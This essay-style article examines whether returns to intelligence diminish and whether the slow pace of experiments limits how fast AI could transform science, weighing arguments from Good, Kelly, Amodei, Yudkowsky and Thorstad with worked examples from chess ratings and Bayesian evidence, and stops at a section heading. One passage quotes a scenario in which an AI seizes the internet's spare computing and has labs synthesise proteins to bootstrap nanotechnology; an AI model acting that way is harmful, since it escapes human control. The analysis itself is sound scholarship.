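# Diminishing returns to intelligence and the limits on how fast AI can learn from the world

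## The dispute over fast machine progress, and its basic terms

An intelligence explosion is a period of accelerating progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems improving AI. It is expected to produce superintelligence, meaning an AI that clearly outperforms the best people, or large organisations, at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some forecasters say such a system would then transform science and technology within months or even days. Critics make two main arguments against this. The first is that each further gain in intelligence, roughly the ability to achieve goals and to learn, brings less benefit than the one before. The second is that learning about the world takes observations and experiments, many of which can't be sped up by thinking faster. These arguments often appear together, but they are distinct and rest on different evidence.

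### The argument for an explosion

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

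The date was wrong, but the argument does not depend on it. It does depend on a step that Good left implicit and that the Oxford researcher Toby Ord spells out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The design process has to repeat, with each system building a more capable successor. Repetition alone does not produce an explosion. Suppose the first machine's successor is better by ten points on some scale, the next by five, the next by two and a half, and so on. Every machine improves on its designer, but none is ever twenty points better than the first. Or suppose the gains hold steady but each new machine takes five years to build and test. Progress then continues at an even pace. The 1965 premises fit both cases, so "unquestionably" was too strong. Ord draws a similar distinction between the size of the improvement in each cycle and what he calls the generation time, which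 is how long each cycle takes.

The stronger claim concerns what happens outside AI. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, quotes a version of it in his 2008 essay *Thinkism*. In this version, a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours and works out how artificial proteins fold in a few hours more. It emails rush orders to laboratories that synthesise proteins. Two days later a courier delivers the proteins, which assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced nanotechnology.

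Even in this story, the machine waits two days for a parcel. The story is fast because the machine has to wait for a delivery only once, since the first batch works as designed and it doesn't need to order another. Much of the disagreement is about whether a very intelligent designer could count on the first batch working.

### "Thinkism" and an answer to it

Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He did not doubt that people could build a machine smarter than themselves, and he allowed that one might appear well before 2045, but he said "not much" would happen the next day. No intelligence, he argued, could discover how a cell ages by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, because the literature does not contain enough of the right data. Experiments have to supply the rest, and experiments on living things take days, months or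 years because thinking faster does not speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulation can run faster than the process it models, but somebody still has to check it against the real process, which runs at its own speed.

This is a good argument that an AI could not cure cancer in a day, but a much weaker argument that it could not do so in five years. Kelly granted that a superhuman AI would speed up science, and hoped the speedup would be significant, but he did not estimate its size. His examples therefore don't fully support his conclusion that the transformation will always recede as people approach it.

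*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to the essay, split the matter into two questions: how much an agent can infer from the data it already has, and whether experiments can go faster than people are used to. On inference, it pointed to discoveries that people missed for centuries despite having what they needed to make them. Lenses, for example, are at least 2,700 years old, but the microscope is far younger. It also argued that experiments could be quicker, smaller, better chosen and run in parallel, as in a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once. Running tests in parallel helps a lot when the question is which of many compounds works, but much less when nobody can design the next test until the current one has finished.

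### Intelligence as one input among several

The most useful terms for the dispute come from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei imagined an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asked how much faster the world would then change, and rejected two extreme answers.

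One extreme view is that such an AI would transform the world within seconds or days. He objects that hardware takes time to build and biological experiments take time to run. The opposite view is that data and social factors already limit progress so tightly that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He finds this equally implausible, since he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very able people would make rapid progress. He concedes that careful writers, including Tyler Cowen and Matt Yglesias, have raised it as a serious concern.

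To work out what lies between, Amodei borrows from economics. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when the other inputs stay the same. For example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little. Planes are then the bottleneck, an input so scarce that adding more of the others barely raises output. He proposes treating intelligence as an input and asking, for each task, how much being smarter helps and over what timescale. Returns to intelligence here means how much more of some goal an agent achieves when it becomes more intelligent, all else equal.

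He then names five things that might run short when intelligence is plentiful:

- Speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at a fixed rate, people take time to answer, and many experiments have to come in sequence because each builds on the last. A project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can shorten.
- Need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
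- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- Constraints from humans. Laws, the rules for clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments can hold back a technology that already works. Nuclear power and supersonic flight are two of his examples.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a certain minimum of energy for every bit it erases.

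These limit different things. The speed of the world and the need for data restrict what the machine can find out. Constraints from humans would hold back even a machine that had already found the answer. For example, a sound reactor design still needs a licence. Physical laws limit what anyone can build, but that limit may matter little if present technology is far below it.

Amodei also expects most of these limits to weaken over time. A clever enough researcher might learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, build the bigger accelerator, or help reform the trial system. In his phrase, intelligence "routes around" the obstacles, although it cannot change the laws of physics. This is partly why he thinks the rate of major discoveries in biology could rise tenfold or more.

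He offers the framework as a guess. It lists five factors but does not quantify them, so a project that "may have an irreducible minimum" duration might need ten years or ten days. Someone who expects very fast change can accept all five factors and still argue that a superintelligence would get around the soft ones in weeks. Only evidence about particular fields can settle who is right.

### Two theses, often confused

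In a footnote, Amodei assumes that AI will probably help create even more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than one might imagine because of "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence". His explanation is that factors other than intelligence eventually become the limit. This remark contains two claims that are worth separating.

The diminishing-returns thesis is that each equal increase in an agent's intelligence contributes less to achieving its goal than the one before, though the gain may remain positive. The slow-data thesis is that an agent can get the information it needs from the world only at a limited rate, and that thinking faster does not raise this rate.

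Diminishing returns to intelligence and limits on how fast AI can learn from the world can each occur without the other. Imagine a machine that plays noughts and crosses and also breeds apple trees. It already plays perfectly, so more intelligence would not improve its results against a competent opponent, even though it has no missing information to wait for. For the apple trees, suppose each step up in intelligence improves the machine's choice of which trees to cross by the same amount. Returns to intelligence then do not diminish, but if a seedling takes six years to fruit, the machine must still wait that long to taste the result of each cross.

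Slow data and diminishing returns are easy to confuse because slow data can cause diminishing returns. Once the breeder has drawn every lesson from the last harvest, further thought yields little until the next one. The cause matters because the remedies differ. A genetic test that predicted flavour from a leaf would make extra intelligence valuable to the breeder again, but nothing would make it valuable in noughts and crosses.

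*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, lists diminishing returns and time-intensive processes as separate frictions on AI progress. The others are shortages of computing power or data, and tasks that resist automation. Chan, Winter and colleagues have some evidence on diminishing returns, but say they lack direct evidence on how far time-intensive processes could hold progress back.

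They also argue that AI agents can quickly test changes to AI software, whereas advances in biology might have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback. This limits how widely Kelly's objection to "thinkism" applies, because his examples come from cells, bodies and particle colliders. He could be right about all of them and an intelligence explosion could still happen, followed by years of waiting for laboratory results.

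### What the words should and should not assume

A careless definition of intelligence can decide the dispute in advance. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, starts from a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter devised. It defines an agent's intelligence as its average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Nobody can compute this score, but it captures the idea of general ability well. It also makes a more intelligent agent achieve more on average by definition. How much more the agent achieves on a particular goal, such as curing a cancer, remains an open question, and the average gives little guidance on it. Amodei's looser definition, a general problem-solving ability that includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity, does not make success part of what intelligence means.

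Superintelligence also needs a careful definition. Genewein and colleagues define it as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and that does the same work perhaps ten times faster. But if the problem includes a five-year trial, the speed requirement assumes that the machine can shorten the trial or do without it, which proponents of the slow-data thesis dispute. This is why the definition at the start is restricted to cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues also call such a system "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and include real time among its limits, because experiments can't run faster than the processes they study when no simulation is precise enough, as may be the case for organisms or economies.

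*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three related terms that can be confused. Recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, in which a system gets better at improving itself or its successors. An intelligence explosion is the process that this mechanism might drive, and the singularity is the supposed end state of that process.

### AI in late 2026

AI systems now do part of the work of designing AI systems. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, according to which AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The best systems now finish AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, while the best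 systems in 2023 managed tasks that take experts seconds.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it announced the start of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that performs at about the human level on most cognitive tasks. By 18 November, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released newer flagship models, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) names several companies working on self-improving AI, including one called Recursive.

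Genewein and colleagues list achievements that include a proof about the equations of fluid flow, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system's core. A computer or a careful reader can check such work without waiting for results from cell cultures or patients. The list also includes a biomedical system that compares competing hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs, but the hypotheses it produces still need testing.

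Current AI systems are not superintelligent. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days. They judge that automating AI research has not yet raised productivity enough for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

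## What it means for returns to intelligence to diminish

If V(x) is the amount of its goal that an agent with intelligence x achieves, with everything else held fixed, then the return to one more unit of intelligence is V(x + 1) − V(x). Returns diminish over a range of x if this difference shrinks as x increases through that range. Diminishing returns do not by themselves cap what the agent can achieve. If V(x) = √x, for instance, the difference keeps shrinking but V still grows without limit.

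The shape of the curve depends on how one measures the goal. Suppose a machine gets 90 per cent of its judgements right, an upgrade raises this to 99 per cent, and another raises it to 99.9. Each upgrade removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors. If the goal is to answer separate questions, returns diminish sharply, because the first upgrade adds nine correct answers in every hundred and the second adds less than one. If the goal is to complete a plan in which every step has to be right, returns grow, because the number of steps the machine can take before a mistake becomes more likely than not rises from 6 to 68 with the first upgrade and to 692 with the second.

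Whether returns diminish also depends on how one measures intelligence. Designers of IQ tests rank people by their answers and fit the ranks to a bell curve, with 15 points to a standard deviation, so the step from 100 to 115 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 130 to 145. Stretching the upper part of the scale can straighten a curve that showed diminishing returns, although stretching that keeps the order the same doesn't change whether more intelligence helps at all or whether performance has a ceiling. A claim that returns diminish needs an input with real units, such as computing power, money or hours of research, or at least a stated scale.

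### Ceilings, logarithms and reinvestment

Performance at noughts and crosses has a ceiling because the game is so small. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and a cheap computer can examine them all. Chance can also limit performance. Nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run, and no forecast is better than giving heads a 50 per cent chance.

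Other tasks have no apparent upper limit on performance, but each further gain of the same size takes more computing than the last. A planning program that has ten options at every step, and checks every sequence, needs ten times as much computing for each further step it looks ahead. If each step of foresight improves its performance by a fixed amount b, then its performance is V = a + b log₁₀ C, where C is the computing it uses. Going from one unit of computing to ten then improves performance as much as going from one million to ten million. The return to a single extra unit of computing falls towards zero, yet V has no upper bound. If computing grows by a constant percentage each year, performance improves by a constant amount each year.

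Things change again if the agent uses its gains to become smarter. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2013) called this cognitive reinvestment and argued that the returns on it determine whether there will be an intelligence explosion. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. The course of a nuclear chain reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below one and grows exponentially if k is above one. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

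A k below one corresponds to what Yudkowsky calls an intelligence fizzle, a view he describes but does not hold. On this view, an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gains only log(w), so it puts w + log(w) into the next round, and so on. If w is a million and the logarithm is base ten, the first round yields 6 units and the second about 6.000003, so reinvesting the gains adds almost nothing to the next round's yield.

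That result depends on counting the gain in the same units as the work. If the gains instead make the AI faster at research, growth depends on how much work each doubling of its speed takes. If every doubling takes the same amount of work and the first takes a year, the next takes six months, the one after that three months, and the whole series would fit into two years if physics allowed it to continue. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, every doubling takes a year and growth is exponential. If each takes three times as much, they take 12 months, 18 months, 27 months and so on, and growth slows. Improvement can therefore get harder at every step while growth still accelerates, as long as the work per doubling rises less than twofold each time.

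### A worked example from chess

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player with a lead of D points has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as one and a draw as a half.

| Lead in rating points | Expected score | Gain per 100 points since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – |
| 100 | 64% | 14 percentage points |
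| 200 | 76% | 12 |
| 400 | 91% | 7.5 |
| 800 | 99% | 2 |

Against a fixed opponent, returns to rating points diminish quickly. A player who already leads by 800 points raises their expected score by less than half a percentage point by gaining another 100. The extra strength is still useful if the opponent improves. If the opponent gains 600 points, the lead drops to 200, and every point of it matters again. The weaker player also scores poorly long before the curve flattens, with an expected score of 24 per cent when 200 points behind and 9 per cent when 400 behind.

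Small advantages also grow over repeated contests. If there are no draws, a player who wins 64 per cent of games will win a 21-game match about nine times in ten.

This matters for AI because one worry is about relative position. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* describes how an AI that can improve itself gains a compounding advantage over its rivals. In this account, the process could be quite rapid if returns do not diminish substantially. The chess example suggests that this condition is stricter than necessary, because a project whose absolute gains are shrinking can still beat its rivals if it stays far enough ahead of them.

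But chess players start with equal material. A grandmaster who starts without a queen will lose to many players rated hundreds of points lower, and a government or a large company facing a cleverer AI might start with a much bigger material advantage than a queen. Many goals also aren't contests. Whether a drug shrinks a tumour doesn't depend on how far its designer is ahead of the next best chemist, so only the absolute return to intelligence matters for goals like that.

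### What more computing has bought

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) provides the best-known evidence for logarithmic returns. It uses historical records of computing use and performance on five problems to estimate how performance changed with each tenfold increase in computing. The records include chess programs from 1957 to 2019, weather data from the American agency NOAA, the success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells, and results from a recurring competition to predict proteins' folded shapes.

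| Problem | Improvement per tenfold computing | Observations | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 104 | 49% |
| Temperature three days ahead | error falls by 0.33°F | 22 | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 5 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points in drilling success | 33 | 85% |

In all five, steady gains required exponential growth in computing power. The average error in NOAA's three-day temperature forecast, for example, fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, while the agency's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. Thompson and colleagues concluded that computing had driven much of the progress only because it became so much cheaper, and that progress would slow if chips stopped improving.

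The evidence is stronger for some of the five cases than for others. The protein result is based on five models, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers in the review reported how much computing the work had used. The oil result covers only BP, because three other companies planned for the study were dropped, two for having too few data points and one for implausible figures. The BP estimate was also made after removing a downward trend, which arose because the easiest wells were drilled first.

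Thompson and colleagues also fitted the same data with a power law, in which a tenfold increase in computing multiplies performance by a fixed factor. It fits about as well as the logarithm. The estimated exponents are small, 0.05 for chess and at most 0.11 for any of the five, so returns diminish steeply on either curve. The two curves would diverge over many more tenfold increases, though, and the existing data can't show which one performance would follow.

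Better software also makes the returns to computing harder to measure, because people improved the programs while the hardware grew. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, with the later program Deep Rybka 3. Deep Blue did 11.8 billion operations a second and had a rating of around 2,700. Deep Rybka 3 was rated 500 points higher, at 3,202, with about a fifth of the computing, 2.4 billion operations a second. Thompson and colleagues accept that their figures implicitly include the changes in algorithms needed to make use of bigger computers. Their claim that computing caused the gains rests mainly on engineers' own tests, such as letting a one-hour weather calculation run for two hours to see if the forecast improves.

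The study mainly measured returns to computing. If skill at chess counts as a kind of intelligence, the study shows how much computing it takes to produce intelligence, but not how useful intelligence is once someone has it. In chess, a tenfold advantage in computing gives a lead of 242 points, which the Elo formula converts into an expected score of 80 per cent, whether the two sides have ten units and one or ten million and one million. The gain per unit of computing is tiny in the second case, but the better-equipped side has the same expected score.

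### Yudkowsky and Thorstad on self-improvement

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) uses these findings to argue against a strong version of the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and he notes that most proponents have faster growth in mind. He answers two of them, the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, but not the argument from human evolution that Yudkowsky had made in 2013. That argument is worth considering because it is the most developed case against diminishing returns and is based on a different kind of evidence.

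Yudkowsky starts from the fossil record, in which the later steps in human evolution did not take far longer than the earlier ones. They should have if each step up in cognition had required exponentially more natural selection. Roughly 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and roughly 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. The change also didn't require a hundredfold increase in hardware, since human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. He thinks most of the difference comes from better algorithms.

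Yudkowsky's case rests partly on the growth of the brain. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to the immune system or muscles. If extra thinking were of little benefit, mutations that let the brain do the same work on less energy should have led to smaller brains, with the saved energy used elsewhere in the body. Brains grew instead, so he argues that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

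Selection for intelligence may have become much stronger over time, which could have kept the pace constant even as returns fell. Yudkowsky grants that selection probably did intensify, but argues that this can explain only so much. A mutation that raises an animal's reproductive success by a fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through the population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so, where N is the population's size. For a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 500,000, that is a 6 per cent chance and 875 generations. If the benefit of each new mutation had shrunk to almost nothing, evolution would nearly have stopped.

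This reply is weaker than it looks, because the formula concerns reproductive success, and a small gain in cognition can bring a large gain in reproduction when rivals compete for the same mates or food. As in the chess example, a slight lead can win the contest. Yudkowsky recognises this problem in sexual selection, where everyone prefers whoever seems even slightly cleverer, but it applies to other contests between humans too. He also concedes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do now, and that there has been no strong selection for bigger brains very recently. Difficult births might explain part of that, and so might a levelling-off in the value of extra intelligence.

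People went to the Moon and chimpanzees did not, but no human brain did it alone. Much of the gap may come from language, which lets people pass on what they have learned, and that change can happen only once. If so, the leap from chimpanzee to human is weak evidence of what a further leap in brainpower would achieve. Yudkowsky takes this argument seriously, but replies that people may have only just crossed such thresholds. They can't copy a skill directly from one mind to another, rewrite their own mental processes or move onto a bigger brain, and an AI might be able to do all three. He has no measurement to support this, and says that claims about one-time gains are hard to confirm or refute from growth records.

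Finally, he extends the argument from evolution to engineering. Natural selection is blind and slow, so whatever it could produce easily should be easier still for engineers, who can plan ahead. The difficulty of building minds did not rise sharply on the way to human intelligence, so he sees no reason why it should rise sharply just above that level.

Chalmers argued that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, and gave the difference between Alan Turing and an average person as an example. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't establish that the relationship holds through many rounds of improvement. The fossil record is better evidence than the example of Turing, but the same objection applies because it covers the range from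 apes to people, and the dispute is about intelligence above the human level.

The two writers fill that gap with different presumptions. Thorstad holds that sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim, so its proponents must produce correspondingly strong evidence. Yudkowsky holds that a sudden rise in difficulty just above the human level would be an odd coincidence, so whoever predicts one bears the burden of proof. He is right about a sudden rise, but a gradual one needs no coincidence, and over enough rounds of improvement it would also stop explosive growth.

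Thorstad gives several reasons to expect a gradual rise. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and economists have a good deal of evidence for this pattern. Physical limits are also getting closer, since transistors are only about ten atoms wide. Finally, the slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can run. If an AI speeds up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole algorithm becomes at most ten times faster.

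This last argument is sound, but a tenfold speed-up is still large. Yudkowsky would add that an AI would work on whatever was holding it back, whereas uranium cannot remove the rods that absorb its neutrons. How much that helps depends on whether the remaining tenth of the work is an awkward piece of software or, say, the construction of a chip factory.

Thorstad's remaining reason, which relies on Thompson and colleagues, is that exponential growth in computing has at best produced linear growth in performance. Exponential growth in intelligence would therefore need faster-than-exponential growth in computing. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He invites proponents who object to these measures to name another that has grown exponentially.

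Chess ratings are logarithmic by design, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained 37.6 points a year on average. By the Elo formula, their odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grew by about 24 per cent a year. The same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in odds, and it levels off towards a ceiling in percentage of points scored. None of these is the true measure of intelligence. Thorstad therefore can't show that intelligence grew only linearly, and a prediction of a machine "a thousand times smarter than a human" is indefinite until it specifies a measure.

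Thorstad's argument is strongest against the claim he targets, that intelligence will keep growing through many orders of magnitude. He allows that falling research productivity may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Building a superintelligence only modestly better than the best people might require no more than that. Even if growth stops well short of many orders of magnitude, such a machine could still arrive and be able to do a great deal.

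### Differences between people

Psychologists have looked for a point at which more intelligence stops helping people. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, has followed thousands of Americans who scored in about the top 1 per cent on reasoning tests in early adolescence. The top quarter of this group went on to earn more doctorates, publish more scientific research and obtain more patents than the bottom quarter, which suggests that differences in ability still matter within the top 1 per cent.

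Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, tested the threshold idea on the general population. They compared test scores in youth with later education, work, health and social life, using four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. Most outcomes either improved in a roughly straight line as scores rose or were almost unrelated to them. They found no score above which further ability stopped being useful, and no sign that high ability did harm.

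A Swedish study seems to contradict this. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, matched the wages of 59,000 men to their cognitive scores on the army's conscription test. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year. Beyond that, they levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them.

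Brown and colleagues examine how people of a given ability fare later, whereas Keuschnigg and colleagues examine the ability of people on a given income. If every extra point of ability raised a man's expected wage by the same amount, but one man in a hundred also got an enormous pay rise through luck or family connections, the best-paid group would consist largely of these lucky men, whose ability is nothing special. Average ability would then level off at the top of the pay scale even though the return to ability never fell. The Swedish data show that very high pay depends heavily on things other than test scores, but they don't show that extra ability stops raising pay.

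None of this is strong evidence about machines far beyond the human range. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, and a straight line between IQs of 70 and 145 is compatible with a sharp bend at the equivalent of 200. A score of 200 also has little meaning, because there is no group of people against whom to calibrate the test. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, the score is so rare that we would expect nobody alive to have it.

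People also don't differ from one another in the ways that matter most for a comparison with AI. Yudkowsky notes that brain size has a correlation of only about 0.3 with IQ, and that John von Neumann, often described as the cleverest person of his time, evidently didn't need a brain twice the normal size. An AI developer can hope to make, or at least approximate, changes like adding ten times the neurons or running the system a hundred times faster. The studies contain no cases of such changes because nobody can make them to a person.

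### Is there room above people in forecasting and persuasion?

A more direct approach is to pick tasks that matter and ask how close people already are to the best possible performance. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor did this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They thought that chess, where machines are far better than people, was a poor guide to most real-world tasks. Many tasks involve a large amount of unavoidable error because the events are partly random, and Narayanan and Kapoor believed that people often perform close to the limit this sets.

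"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Results from 2026 have made the persuasion half hard to defend. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The canvassers were therefore achieving little more than a third of what was possible, and perhaps much less.

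Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving to charity is not necessarily against the donor's interests, since donors may be glad they gave. This is a fair reading of their prediction, and persuading someone to hand over a password or vote against their own livelihood may well be harder. But the AI's advantage still counts against the more general claim that skilled people are already close to the limit in persuasion. It is less clear how much of that advantage came from intelligence. A system that has more facts available and never gets tired or embarrassed could beat a canvasser without being any cleverer, and making it cleverer might then add little.

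The evidence on forecasting is harder to judge. In 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. This shows that machines can match good human forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about geopolitical events and teams, and combining many people's forecasts usually gives a better result than relying on one. Coming first among individual entrants in one season is an easier standard to meet, and with many entrants the winner usually has some luck.

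A first-place finish also doesn't show how large the margin was. If most of the remaining error is chance, the best forecaster might be only slightly more accurate than the tenth best and still finish ahead over enough questions. An AI could therefore win every cup from now on even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the ceiling. To prove them wrong, it would have to beat good teams by a wide margin on the kind of question they named.

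## How much can be worked out without new data

If a very intelligent machine could work out most of what it needs from existing data, slow experiments would hardly hold it back. The best-known case that it could is Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, astronomers see stars change brightness, one each second for a month and a half, in a pattern that spells out about 4.2 million binary digits. The digits form a picture of a universe with different physics. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and from a handful of them people infer much of that universe's physics. They eventually outwit its inhabitants, who are slower and less intelligent, and for whom only three days have passed since they began speaking to Earth.

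Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He writes that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, as a hypothesis under consideration though perhaps not the favourite. He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if a bent blade of grass was in view.

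### What three frames of an apple contain

The computational physicist who writes as titotal examined this claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) and agreed that a reasoner could learn a surprising amount from a few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the middle of the red patch shifts more than its edges, which suggests a solid three-dimensional object. A third frame can show that the apple is speeding up. After that the gains shrink fast, and frame 21 shows almost nothing new.

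Gravity is much harder to infer from video. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but a video of two falling apples shows them dropping side by side without drawing together. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart accelerate towards each other at about 0.00000000003 metres per second squared. (titotal's figure is ten times too low, which doesn't affect the argument.) Over three frames, at 30 frames a second, each apple would move less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times more force. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

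The video also fits many other explanations. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, the attraction might depend on some unseen property like electric charge, or the camera might be in an accelerating rocket. To prefer Newton's account, the reasoner would have to suppose that something out of view is about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the video. General relativity would be even harder to infer, because in ordinary conditions its predictions barely differ from Newton's. Its classic tests were a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and the bending of starlight by less than a thousandth of a degree as it passes the Sun. The pictures of an apple and of grass in titotal's essay are also computer-generated, and the code that made them used neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's.

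titotal is right that the frames can't make general relativity probable. But Yudkowsky claimed only that the reasoner would think of it, and the example of the rocket makes that claim a little more plausible. Einstein started from the same observation, that a person in a closed box can't distinguish gravity from steady acceleration. A machine that runs through simple mathematical theories might well put his on its list. titotal considers this reading and rejects it, because what matters is whether the reasoner can use what it has learned. That seems fair. Someone who has a correct theory on a list of thousands, with no way to pick it out, can't build anything that depends on it.

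The story's plot supports titotal here. After the first picture, a planet full of geniuses thinks for ten years and still has two leading theories. One is that the picture is a projection from a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. The second picture rules out the existing automaton theories within its first 128 digits, or about two minutes. The third forces a major revision of the surviving theory.

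### Bits of evidence

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, says how much a given set of data can do to separate two hypotheses, A and B:

odds after the data = odds before the data × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

Here "odds" means the odds of A against B, and P(data | A) is the probability of seeing the data if A is true. An observation that doubles the odds provides one bit of evidence. A hypothesis with prior odds of one in a million needs about 20 bits to become as likely as not, because doubling a number 20 times multiplies it by about a million. About seven more bits raise its probability to 99 per cent.

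As Yudkowsky notes, one binary digit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and most digits rule out far less. Suppose hypothesis A is that a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and hypothesis B is that it does so 50 per cent of the time. If A is true, each flip provides on average only 0.029 bits of evidence for A over B, so 20 bits take about 700 flips, and no amount of thought about the first ten can replace the rest. A webcam frame contains millions of digits, but very few of them may be relevant to the question. An example from titotal is a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a pitch-black room with the lens cap on.

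When theories A and B give the data the same probability, the likelihood ratio is one and the data supply no bits of evidence, however intelligent the reader is. Amodei's example of particle physics is such a case. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, and rival accounts of how particles get their mass survived until 2012, when experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider found it. Many current theories add particles that are too heavy for that collider to make. These theories predict almost the same collisions as the accepted theory, so the existing results barely count for or against them. A much more intelligent physicist would have no better way of choosing between them until someone made a measurement for which the theories predict different results.

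Old data can also contain evidence that nobody has used, because nobody has worked out what a theory predicts about them. Urbain Le Verrier reported in 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. His result became strong evidence for general relativity in 1915, when Einstein calculated, without needing any new measurement, that the theory predicted the extra drift. Scientific archives may contain many more cases like this, which is probably the best reason to think a superintelligence would learn a great deal from them that people have missed. But nobody had measured the bending of starlight, which the theory also predicted, so astronomers had to travel to an eclipse in 1919 to test it.

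### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

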